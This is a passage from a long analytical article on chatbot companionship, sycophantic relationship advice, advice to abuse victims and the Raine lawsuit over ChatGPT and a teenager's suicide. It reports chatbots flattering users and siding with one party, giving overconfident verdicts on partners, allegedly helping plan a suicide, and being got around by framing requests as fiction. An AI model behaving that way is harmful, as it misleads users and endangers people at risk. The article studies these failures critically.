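Some research is more favourable. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which Replika users reported less loneliness, greater well-being and, in one case, fewer suicidal thoughts. These studies have the same weakness as those of heavy users, but in the opposite direction, because people who find a chatbot useless tend to stop using it and so are not surveyed. De Freitas and several co-authors also ran a study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which they cite as causal evidence of a benefit.

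This need not contradict the British trial. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot, though this effect shrank over the weeks. A chatbot may relieve loneliness in the short term without improving how people feel a month later.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no detectable overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, but with about 90 people in each group, the trial could have missed an effect as large as 0.3 standard deviations. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

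Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day, while a browser extension blocked the sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also socialized more in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group's mood and general well-being did not improve significantly.

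Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, so even a chatbot that never discusses feelings may replace small contacts between people. The benefit was greater for those who had held an account longer, but not for those who used AI for more hours a day. The finding on daily hours doesn't fit well with the theory that the harm comes from the amount of time spent.

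An effect of 0.10 is small, and participants knew which group they were in. The two-week group could also earn $80 for abstaining, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. Before the end, 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. The result needs to be replicated. Still, the earlier trials were too small to detect an effect of this size reliably.

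Averages may also hide differences between people who want a chatbot's support and people who are assigned it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same nine-group design as the MIT experiment. AI support was better only for people who chose it, but it shifted preferences even among people who had not. The first finding supports letting adults decide for themselves, but the second complicates that argument because a company's product may have helped create the preferences the company respects.

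### The missing trial of erotic chat

None of these trials assigned anyone to erotic chat. The closest condition, the British trial's combination of a warm chatbot and emotional topics, is still quite different. Sexual conversation might strengthen attachment, as OpenAI's advisory council feared, or its novelty might wear off even faster. The Replika data cover people who lost the feature and cannot show whether they had been better off with it.

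Researchers could run a trial of erotic chat with verified adults who already want it. They would give a randomly chosen half access at once and the rest after six months, and compare the two groups' loneliness, relationships and dependence in the meantime. Nobody would receive sexual content they had not asked for, and loneliness would not affect who got it first. The researchers would have to decide in advance how to end the trial, since suddenly cutting off the participants would repeat what Luka did in 2023.

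## Relationship advice from chatbots that side with the user

People use general-purpose chatbots far more often to ask about their human partners than for romantic role-play. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice.

Companies have filtered relationship advice lightly, if at all. A question about whether to forgive a boyfriend contains nothing illegal or explicit, and friends and newspaper columnists answer such questions without a licence, so blocking them would be over-refusal. The risk lies in the answer, because the chatbot has only one person's account of a quarrel and cannot ask the other person what happened. Companies also train their models partly on users' ratings, and the person rating the advice is the one who told the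 story. If people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, training will make the model agree more.

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* in August 2025, a few months after it withdrew an over-agreeable update to GPT-4o. Under the approach described there, ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer when a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend. It should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons, "guiding—not deciding". This rule is sensible for a chatbot that knows only one side, but it does not remove the bias, because a list of pros and cons based entirely on an angry user's account will probably favour leaving.

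### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that the models endorsed users' conduct 49 per cent more often than people did. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was 48 per cent higher, apparently meaning percentage points, which would put it near 87 per cent. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

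For a harder test, the researchers took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. They used only posts in which readers had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The Decoder recounts one in which somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. In the top reply, a reader explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

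A score of 51 per cent does not by itself prove flattery, since random guessing would score about the same. A better test is to give a model each side of the same dispute separately. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 disputes and more recent versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In one version of a dispute, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for a much-needed night with colleagues without cooking for her 15-year-old and a cousin. Both were told they were not at fault.

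A flattering chatbot might tell the mother that she had earned a rest and that a 15-year-old can make a sandwich, and tell the teenager that providing dinner is a parent's job and that their anger is justified. Both would return to the argument believing that a neutral judge had backed them. A franker chatbot would ask either of them whether there was food in the house, whether the mother had said she was going out and how often this happened. It would also describe how the evening probably looked to the other person. It could still blame one person more than the other. If the mother had left the children without food three nights running, it should tell her that this was wrong.

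DeepSeek sided with both parties in 43 per cent of disputes on its consumer website and in 82 per cent through its API, the connection that developers use. This was an exception, as the consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, for example in how readily they validated the user or softened criticism. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56, which would raise a rate of 30 per cent to about 76 per cent. Most researchers test chatbots through the API, so they may underestimate how much flattery the public gets. One weakness of the two-sided test is that Klem and Peters had no comparison group of people who each read one version. A friend who heard only the mother's version might also take her side.

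Longer conversations seem to make the problem worse. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) sent 2,400 prompts about romance to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash and followed each reply with "Are you sure?" Both models were more likely to accept the user's premises and moral position in the second reply, though Gemini's moral agreement rose much less. Phrasing the problem as a question, a statement or a command made no consistent difference. The researchers limited replies to 100 tokens (about 75 words), which left little room to question a premise. Their automated scores for accepting premises also often disagreed with human ones, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

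Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier to examine about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The classifier labelled 9 per cent of all these conversations sycophantic, but 25 per cent of those about relationships. In the sycophantic relationship conversations, Claude typically agreed that the other person was in the wrong, or helped the user find romantic intent in ordinary friendliness.

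Anthropic points out that users argue with Claude more often about relationships (in 21 per cent of conversations, against 15 per cent on average elsewhere), and that sycophancy is more common when they do. But this explains little of the gap. Across all topics, the sycophancy rate was 18 per cent with pushback and 9 per cent without. If relationship conversations had followed the same pattern, their rate would have been

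0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 11%

rather than 25. Most of the excess must come from something else, and the one-sided story is the obvious candidate.

Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it improved on other topics too. The test was fairly demanding because the new model had to continue real conversations in which an older one had already been sycophantic. Other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the whole improvement. The result still suggests that a company can reduce sycophancy without stopping its chatbot from discussing relationships.

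None of these studies tested ChatGPT with OpenAI's break-up question, so it is unclear how often it follows that rule. They show that siding with the user was still common in models released well after August 2025.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute described on Reddit, where readers had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds.

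The article's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the instructions for the live chat. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The researchers told one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as ordinary commercial models do. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

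| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare the flattering reply with the critical one. The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. But one conversation still shifted participants' belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to repair the relationship by half a point. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

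These judgments depended on whether the reply took the user's side. Flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effect. Friendly wording made no difference, and telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't either, so an AI label would be a poor safeguard.

Training a model to sound warm can still do harm indirectly, because it may change what the model says. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models retrained to be warmer made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

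No group in the work by Cheng and colleagues talked to a neutral chatbot, which is its main limitation. The half-point gap in willingness to repair could come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more apologetic, or both. A neutral group is hard to create because, as the researchers found, people often took "neutral" replies as approval. That finding also raises a doubt about OpenAI's rule, since a user may hear agreement in a reply that avoids a verdict.

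The researchers also measured intentions immediately after the chat and did not follow participants to see who apologised. Nobody in the live chat knew who had been at fault, so some of the people whom the critical chatbot made more willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

### Why high ratings are a poor guide

Participants preferred the chatbot that flattered them. In the live experiment they rated the quality of its replies 9 per cent higher, its capability 8 per cent higher and its moral integrity 9 per cent higher. They were also 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

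*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that seems to show that chatbots give good advice, in which users preferred an AI's personal advice to equivalent advice from non-experts. The preference is understandable, since a chatbot replies at once, clearly and patiently, and a stranger on Reddit may do none of these things. But the rating measures how the advice felt to the person who asked for it, usually before they had tried it, and leaves out the partner, who may have to live with the result.

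Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the advice. When Cheng and colleagues showed people identical replies, those who believed a human had written them rated their quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. But the supposed source did not change how strongly the replies affected people's judgment, so someone may say they distrust a chatbot's advice and still be swayed by it.

*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compares AI and human replies to people seeking help with their well-being. Under its rules for revising replies, the editor follows reviewers' wishes on tone and detail but must leave out risky advice, such as changing a medication, even if a reviewer asks for it. A company that trains a chatbot on user ratings needs a similar limit, because users can judge whether a reply is kind or clear more easily than whether it is safe.

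### Whether people follow the advice

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 British adults to test whether people follow a chatbot's advice. They randomly assigned most participants to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice.

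That figure is high, but 59.5 per cent of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The 16-percentage-point difference is the better measure of how much more readily people act on personal advice. All these figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62 per cent followed the advice. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. ChatGPT may store months of conversations, so the effect could be larger in ordinary use.

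People who received advice on a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately after the conversation than those who talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened in 6 to 8 per cent of participants in each group, so the advice did not seem to cause noticeable harm.

This does not show that the advice was useless. A person may handle an argument with their sister better without scoring higher on a general well-being questionnaire. The trial also did not compare the chatbot with a friend or with no conversation, and it provides little evidence about sustained use, since each person had one conversation.

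The trial is also weak evidence on safety, because the researchers added a classifier that replaced any reply that looked harmful. Without it, 22 people, or about 1 per cent, would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Instructing GPT-4o to be safe did not measurably reduce the number of such replies.

### When users hand over the decision

A chatbot can give harmless advice and still weaken a user's judgment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic. The team used Claude to classify the conversations by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or lead the user to act against their values.

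Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds. This was the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1 per cent for software development.

In some of these conversations, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, based only on the user's account. Distorted beliefs were most often guesses about what other people were thinking, and some lawsuits allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions about a spouse or relative. In other conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for the user, with instructions on emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Some users asked for the next message right after sending the last one.

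Helping someone word a difficult message becomes a problem when the message no longer expresses what the sender thinks. Some users came back to say they regretted sending Claude's words, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

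User ratings again failed to reveal the problem. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell well below average when users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but it stayed high when they had come to believe something false, because people can only mark down a harm they have noticed. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which reply people would choose. The model neither encouraged nor discouraged the risky replies, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless ones.

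### Advice to people in abusive relationships

Sharma and colleagues list the label "abusive" among Claude's overconfident verdicts. For some users the label is correct, and they may need to hear it. About one in three women worldwide have experienced physical or sexual violence, according to World Health Organization figures in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026). A chatbot that never judges a partner who isn't in the conversation will fail some of these women.

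Users describing an ordinary quarrel tend to leave out their own faults, but a victim of abuse may instead omit what their partner has done. Suppose a woman writes that she keeps making her husband angry by coming home late, and asks how to be more considerate. A chatbot that accepts this framing will suggest texting him earlier and apologising, and will miss the possibility that he controls where she goes and that she is afraid of him. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to apologise as a good outcome, but in this case it could keep her in danger.

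An abuser can use the same agreeableness by saying he is the one who was wronged and asking for a message that will persuade his partner to come home.

The chatbot can help without first establishing the facts. It can explain that monitoring a partner's movements and making threats are warning signs, ask whether the user feels safe, and offer the number of a domestic-violence helpline. As with self-harm, a company can set a low threshold for offering the number. This help should take priority over OpenAI's approach of weighing pros and cons. Sharma and colleagues likewise argue that immediate safety should take precedence over a user's independence in a crisis.

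More detailed advice is harder to get right. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested answers to questions about partners who use phones, accounts or tracking devices to control somebody. Experts rated 268 answers from a GPT model, Claude and two chatbots built for abuse victims, Ruth and Aimee. They judged 86 per cent to be at least partly inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The GPT model had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 54 per cent, and Aimee the highest, at 74 per cent. A technically correct answer can still be unsafe. For example, deleting a tracking app may alert the person who installed it.

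"Imperfect" is a strict standard, and the experts did not rate answers from friends, police officers or search engines for comparison. Still, the specialist chatbots did no better, so sending victims to a dedicated product would not solve the problem. All four chatbots could also help abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions designed to test this.

If chatbots refused to discuss partner abuse at all, victims would lose a private place to ask about it. Many hesitate to tell the police or their family, and *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* describes how expectations about masculinity make this even harder for men. Some turn to anonymous forums such as Reddit for peer support. A chatbot is available at night and doesn't know the user's family. However, a partner who checks the user's phone may read the conversation.

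## ChatGPT and suicidal users: the Raine case

A chatbot is private and available at night, which can help an abused partner but can also lead a suicidal person to confide only in it. Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, first used ChatGPT for homework and later talked to it about his life and his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16.

His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. It was the first lawsuit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Later lawsuits covered a wider range of issues. In one week of October 2026, states and private plaintiffs filed 13 complaints, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

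### From refusal to staying in the conversation

Much of the Raine case concerns OpenAI's rule on how ChatGPT should respond when a user brings up self-harm. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the company's July 2022 behaviour guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that". The guidelines took the same approach to other unwanted content. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for text that incited hatred or glorified violence.

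The first draft of the Model Spec, in May 2024, distinguished between encouraging or enabling self-harm, which OpenAI still prohibited, and talking with users about their mental health. The older rule had treated the two alike. When a user talked about their mental health, the model was now supposed to let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation".

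| Version | Talking about suicidal feelings | Encouraging or enabling self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse | Refuse |
| May 2024 | Should not change or quit the conversation | Must not |
| February 2025 | Should never change or quit the conversation | Must not |
| October 2025 | Should never change or quit the conversation; watch for indirect signs of risk | Must not; same for delusions and mania |

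In February 2025 OpenAI added examples of bad replies to a user who says they might kill themselves. One calls the subject uncomfortable and suggests a different one. Another says that ChatGPT is not a therapist and only gives a helpline number. The good reply first acknowledges the person's feelings, then suggests talking to someone they trust and gives the number. If the user asks about methods, the model should still refuse, but kindly and with the same offer of help.

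In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wanted the same supportive response for people who don't state their intentions when the context strongly suggests a danger to someone's life, for example when a user says that everyone would be better off without them. Two months later it added principles for users under 18, which put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals (*OpenAI's Updating our Model Spec with teen protections (2025)*).

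These documents don't reliably show when ChatGPT's behaviour changed. OpenAI said in the May 2024 draft that it had not yet used the Model Spec in that form, although parts came from documents it had used in training. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published on the day the Raines sued, dates the supportive approach to early 2023. If that is right, ChatGPT had stopped simply refusing more than a year before the published rule changed.

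### What the family alleges

The Raines allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who understood Adam and drew him away from his family. They allege that it discussed suicide methods with him from January 2025 and by April was helping him plan his death. According to the chats they cite, he once wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find, and ChatGPT urged him not to. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT also helped him hide the marks of a suicide attempt in March.

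The family is suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that Altman brought forward the release of GPT-4o in 2024 to compete with Google, leaving too little time for safety testing. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Ostrovsky that OpenAI had done a week of testing instead of months.

In October 2025 the Raine family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards, in May 2024 and again in February 2025, to keep people using ChatGPT. *Amended Complaint* (2025), a summary from the family's side, argues that the rules became contradictory because ChatGPT had to keep talking about self-harm without encouraging it.

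The two instructions are compatible in principle: a helpline volunteer follows both by staying on the line and refusing to help the caller die. But a language model learns from examples and ratings, and if it gets high ratings for warm, continuing conversation, it may learn to keep talking warmly more reliably than it learns to refuse help with suicide. Edelson's point is therefore more convincing as a criticism of how the model was trained than as an interpretation of its rules.

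The summary is less accurate about the text. It describes staying in the conversation as the primary instruction in May 2024 and the ban on encouraging self-harm as secondary, but the ban was a hard rule and staying in the conversation was only a default. The family also argues that in February 2025 OpenAI reduced the ban to preventing "imminent" harm, which would exclude months of suicidal conversation. Self-harm was missing from that version's list of disallowed content, which included copyrighted song lyrics. But the ban remained elsewhere in the document, as Ostrovsky points out, and it applied whether or not the danger was imminent.

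The figures on Adam's use of ChatGPT are more troubling. His family alleges that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6 per cent of them containing self-harm language, to 300 a day in April, 17 per cent of them containing it. Assuming 30 chats a day in January, chats with self-harm language rose from about one every two days to 51 a day.

Most of this increase came after the February change, but that doesn't show the change caused it. His condition may have been worsening for other reasons, which would also have led him to talk to ChatGPT more. It is also unclear how quickly a new version of the Model Spec affected the model he was using.

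### The company's own flags

OpenAI's systems were checking Adam's messages as he wrote them. The family alleges that he mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that the systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. (Bloomberg Government's account differs slightly, with the systems flagging more than 200 mentions by Adam.)

The gap between Adam Raine's 213 mentions of suicide and ChatGPT's 1,275 is large but hard to interpret. ChatGPT's replies are usually longer than the messages they answer, and the count doesn't separate replies that recommend a suicide helpline from dangerous ones.

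The 377 flags are stronger evidence, because they suggest that OpenAI's classifiers had detected a problem. The family says that the company could have stopped the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, and that it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family wants the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over minors' accounts, and automatically end conversations when users discuss suicide methods.

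In August 2025 OpenAI said its staff reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm other people. For users at risk of harming themselves, it described supportive replies, helpline numbers and automatic blocking of unsafe answers. It acknowledged that some content had got past the blocks because a classifier had rated the content as less serious than it was.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, citing a "full reading of his chat history". According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI stated in the filing that Adam had told ChatGPT about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

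OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In the weeks before his death, he told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

OpenAI's other main argument is that Adam misused the product. Its lawyers say he disguised his intentions to get around the warnings, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports. They also cite its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Edelson called the response "disturbing", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

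OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal to protect sensitive information, and in December it reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI also promised to seek only information relevant to the case, although Ostrovsky cites a Financial Times report that it had requested a full list of attendees at Adam's memorial.

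Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant, but they don't settle whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. A history of such thoughts makes it harder to prove that the chatbot changed the outcome. It also makes a good response more important, because self-harm safeguards exist mainly for people who are already suicidal.

Both sides can cite the 100 referrals. They show that ChatGPT often did what OpenAI had trained it to do, but also that it repeatedly recognised a risk and that the same response was not enough. If the family's account of the few replies that helped him plan his death is accurate, 100 correct replies could not make up for them.

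The argument from the usage policies is the weakest. A ban on using ChatGPT for suicide gives OpenAI a reason to close an account, but it is unlikely to deter someone who wants to die. The argument about disguise is stronger, since no filter can catch every false explanation, but it is less persuasive because OpenAI's systems flagged so many of Raine's messages.

### Why safeguards weaken over months of use

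OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT correctly gives a helpline number to a user who mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages gives an answer that violates those safeguards.

The company did not explain the cause in detail. One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. If training consisted mostly of short conversations, one with hundreds of messages differs from most of what the model was trained on. The earlier messages also set a tone and pattern that the model tends to continue, so a friendly exchange about dark subjects makes another friendly reply more likely, even when a refusal is needed.

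Heavy use would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose that ChatGPT handles 99 per cent of self-harm messages safely and that its mistakes are independent of each other. With 51 such messages a day, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is

1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%

in a day, and about 97 per cent in a week. The 99 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows why a safeguard that seems reliable in a single test can fail someone who talks to the chatbot all day.

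ChatGPT's memory adds to the problem because it can carry personal details from one chat to the next, which makes the chatbot feel more like a confidant. In August 2025, however, OpenAI was still researching how to make sure ChatGPT responded appropriately to a user who had mentioned suicide in an earlier chat.

Users can also get around safeguards by presenting a real question as research for a story. Under the Model Spec, the model should generally assume good intentions, and novelists have good reasons to write about suicide. OpenAI blames Adam for disguising his intentions, but the family alleges that ChatGPT suggested he could get answers this way. The model cannot verify the explanation, but it can consider everything else the user has written, such as a description of a suicide attempt the week before, which changes what a request for a story means.

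### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is another possible factor. A sycophantic model may accept a suicidal person's belief that nobody cares about them, where a friend would question it.

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In May, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Results from its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

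This update cannot have affected Adam, who had died two weeks earlier. The rollback returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model he had used, so it didn't fix whatever had gone wrong in his conversations. His family's lawyers criticise GPT-4o as a whole for its flattery. The April update is evidence that OpenAI's pre-release checks could miss sycophancy, but not that the earlier version was equally sycophantic.

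### Safe completions and routing

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a new method called safe completions. Older refusal training mainly taught a model to either answer a request or decline it. Safe completions teaches it to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, which may mean giving a general answer without dangerous detail.

This makes disguising a request less useful, because the limit depends more on what the answer contains than on why the user says they want it. A novelist can get help with a grieving character's thoughts, and so can a suicidal teenager who pretends to be a novelist, but neither should get instructions for suicide. This approach still relies on the model to recognise which details are dangerous, and a partial answer can be harmful if the model gets this wrong.

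In September 2025 OpenAI also began routing conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. It said these models apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. Routing helps only if the system detects the distress first, so it doesn't fix a classifier that underestimates how serious a message is.

### How many users show signs of crisis

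In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users are affected. The numbers of people in the table are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
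| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

The three groups overlap, since someone who is suicidal may also depend on ChatGPT emotionally. The total is therefore between 1.2 million and about 3 million people.

OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are difficult to measure and that its estimates may change a lot. Small errors matter because the groups are such a small share of all users. If the method wrongly counted 0.05 per cent of all users as suicidal, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. The method will also miss people who never say how they feel.

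These figures don't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. With hundreds of millions of users, it would have many suicidal ones even if it had no effect on anyone. The same is true of Altman's estimate, cited by the Raines' side, that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before taking their own lives. He calculated it roughly from the number of suicides worldwide and the share of people who use ChatGPT. According to Ostrovsky, Altman said that ChatGPT had failed to save these people, not that it was responsible for their deaths.

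### What the test scores mean

OpenAI published the estimates together with test results for a GPT-5 update that it had worked on with more than 170 mental-health experts and released on 3 October 2025. The scores in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) are the share of replies that another language model judged to follow the company's rules.

| Test | August version | October version | Fall in failures |
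|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |

heise's *ChatGPT* reported the result roughly as showing that ChatGPT had been mishandling 73 per cent of conversations about psychosis and mania. If that reading were correct, about 409,000 of the 560,000 people a week would have received a bad reply.

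In the notes to the table, OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. The mental-health and emotional-reliance tests did not exist when the August version was released, so OpenAI ran them on that version afterwards.

Suppose the August version had handled 99 per cent of 100,000 such conversations well and failed in 1,000. A tester who wanted a hard test could choose 730 of the failures and 270 of the successes. The model would score 27 per cent on the test, although its failure rate in real use was 1 per cent. At that rate, with one conversation each, the number of people affected would be 5,600 a week instead of 409,000. (The 1 per cent is invented, and the real rate could be much higher.)

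Choosing cases that were difficult for the old model also exaggerates the improvement, because it gives the old model a low score and almost any different model would do better on some of them. OpenAI's estimates from real conversations show smaller improvements in the areas covered by the two new tests. Replies that fell short of the company's standards became 65 per cent less common in conversations about mental health and 80 per cent less common in those about emotional reliance.

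For self-harm, the estimated reduction in bad responses in real conversations was also 65 per cent, which is larger than the improvement in the table. The company's announcement gives another pair of self-harm scores, 77 and 91 per cent, but these come from a different test. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many people still receive bad responses. If ChatGPT had responded badly to 10 per cent of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, a 65 per cent reduction would leave 42,000 people a week receiving bad responses. If it had responded badly to 1 per cent, the figure would be 4,200.

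Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, which is the more relevant comparison for the Raine case. In a sample of 630, they found that the October model gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers about self-harm and suicide. That is a substantial improvement, but the model still gave nearly half as many bad answers as GPT-4o. The experts agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so some of the errors were matters of clinical opinion.

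OpenAI also created a set of long conversations based on real situations and chosen because the model was likely to fail. It estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in longer conversations. This is the most encouraging result for someone in Adam's position, but an error rate of up to 5 per cent would still matter to a person who has such conversations every day.

### Recognising risk that builds up

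In 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", factual notes on earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can consider later. The company keeps them separate from the memory that personalises ChatGPT's replies. It trained ChatGPT to use them to calm a situation, withhold details or suggest something safer. Experts in suicide prevention and forensic psychology helped decide when to create a summary, how much of the past to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

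An invented example shows why this could help. Suppose an ambiguous question about a story has a 1 per cent chance of coming from someone at risk of suicide, but the user disclosed suicidal thoughts three days earlier. If such disclosures are 50 times as common among people at risk as among others, the odds rise from 1:99 to 50:99, or about a 34 per cent chance. That justifies a much more careful reply, even though the message was harmless by itself.

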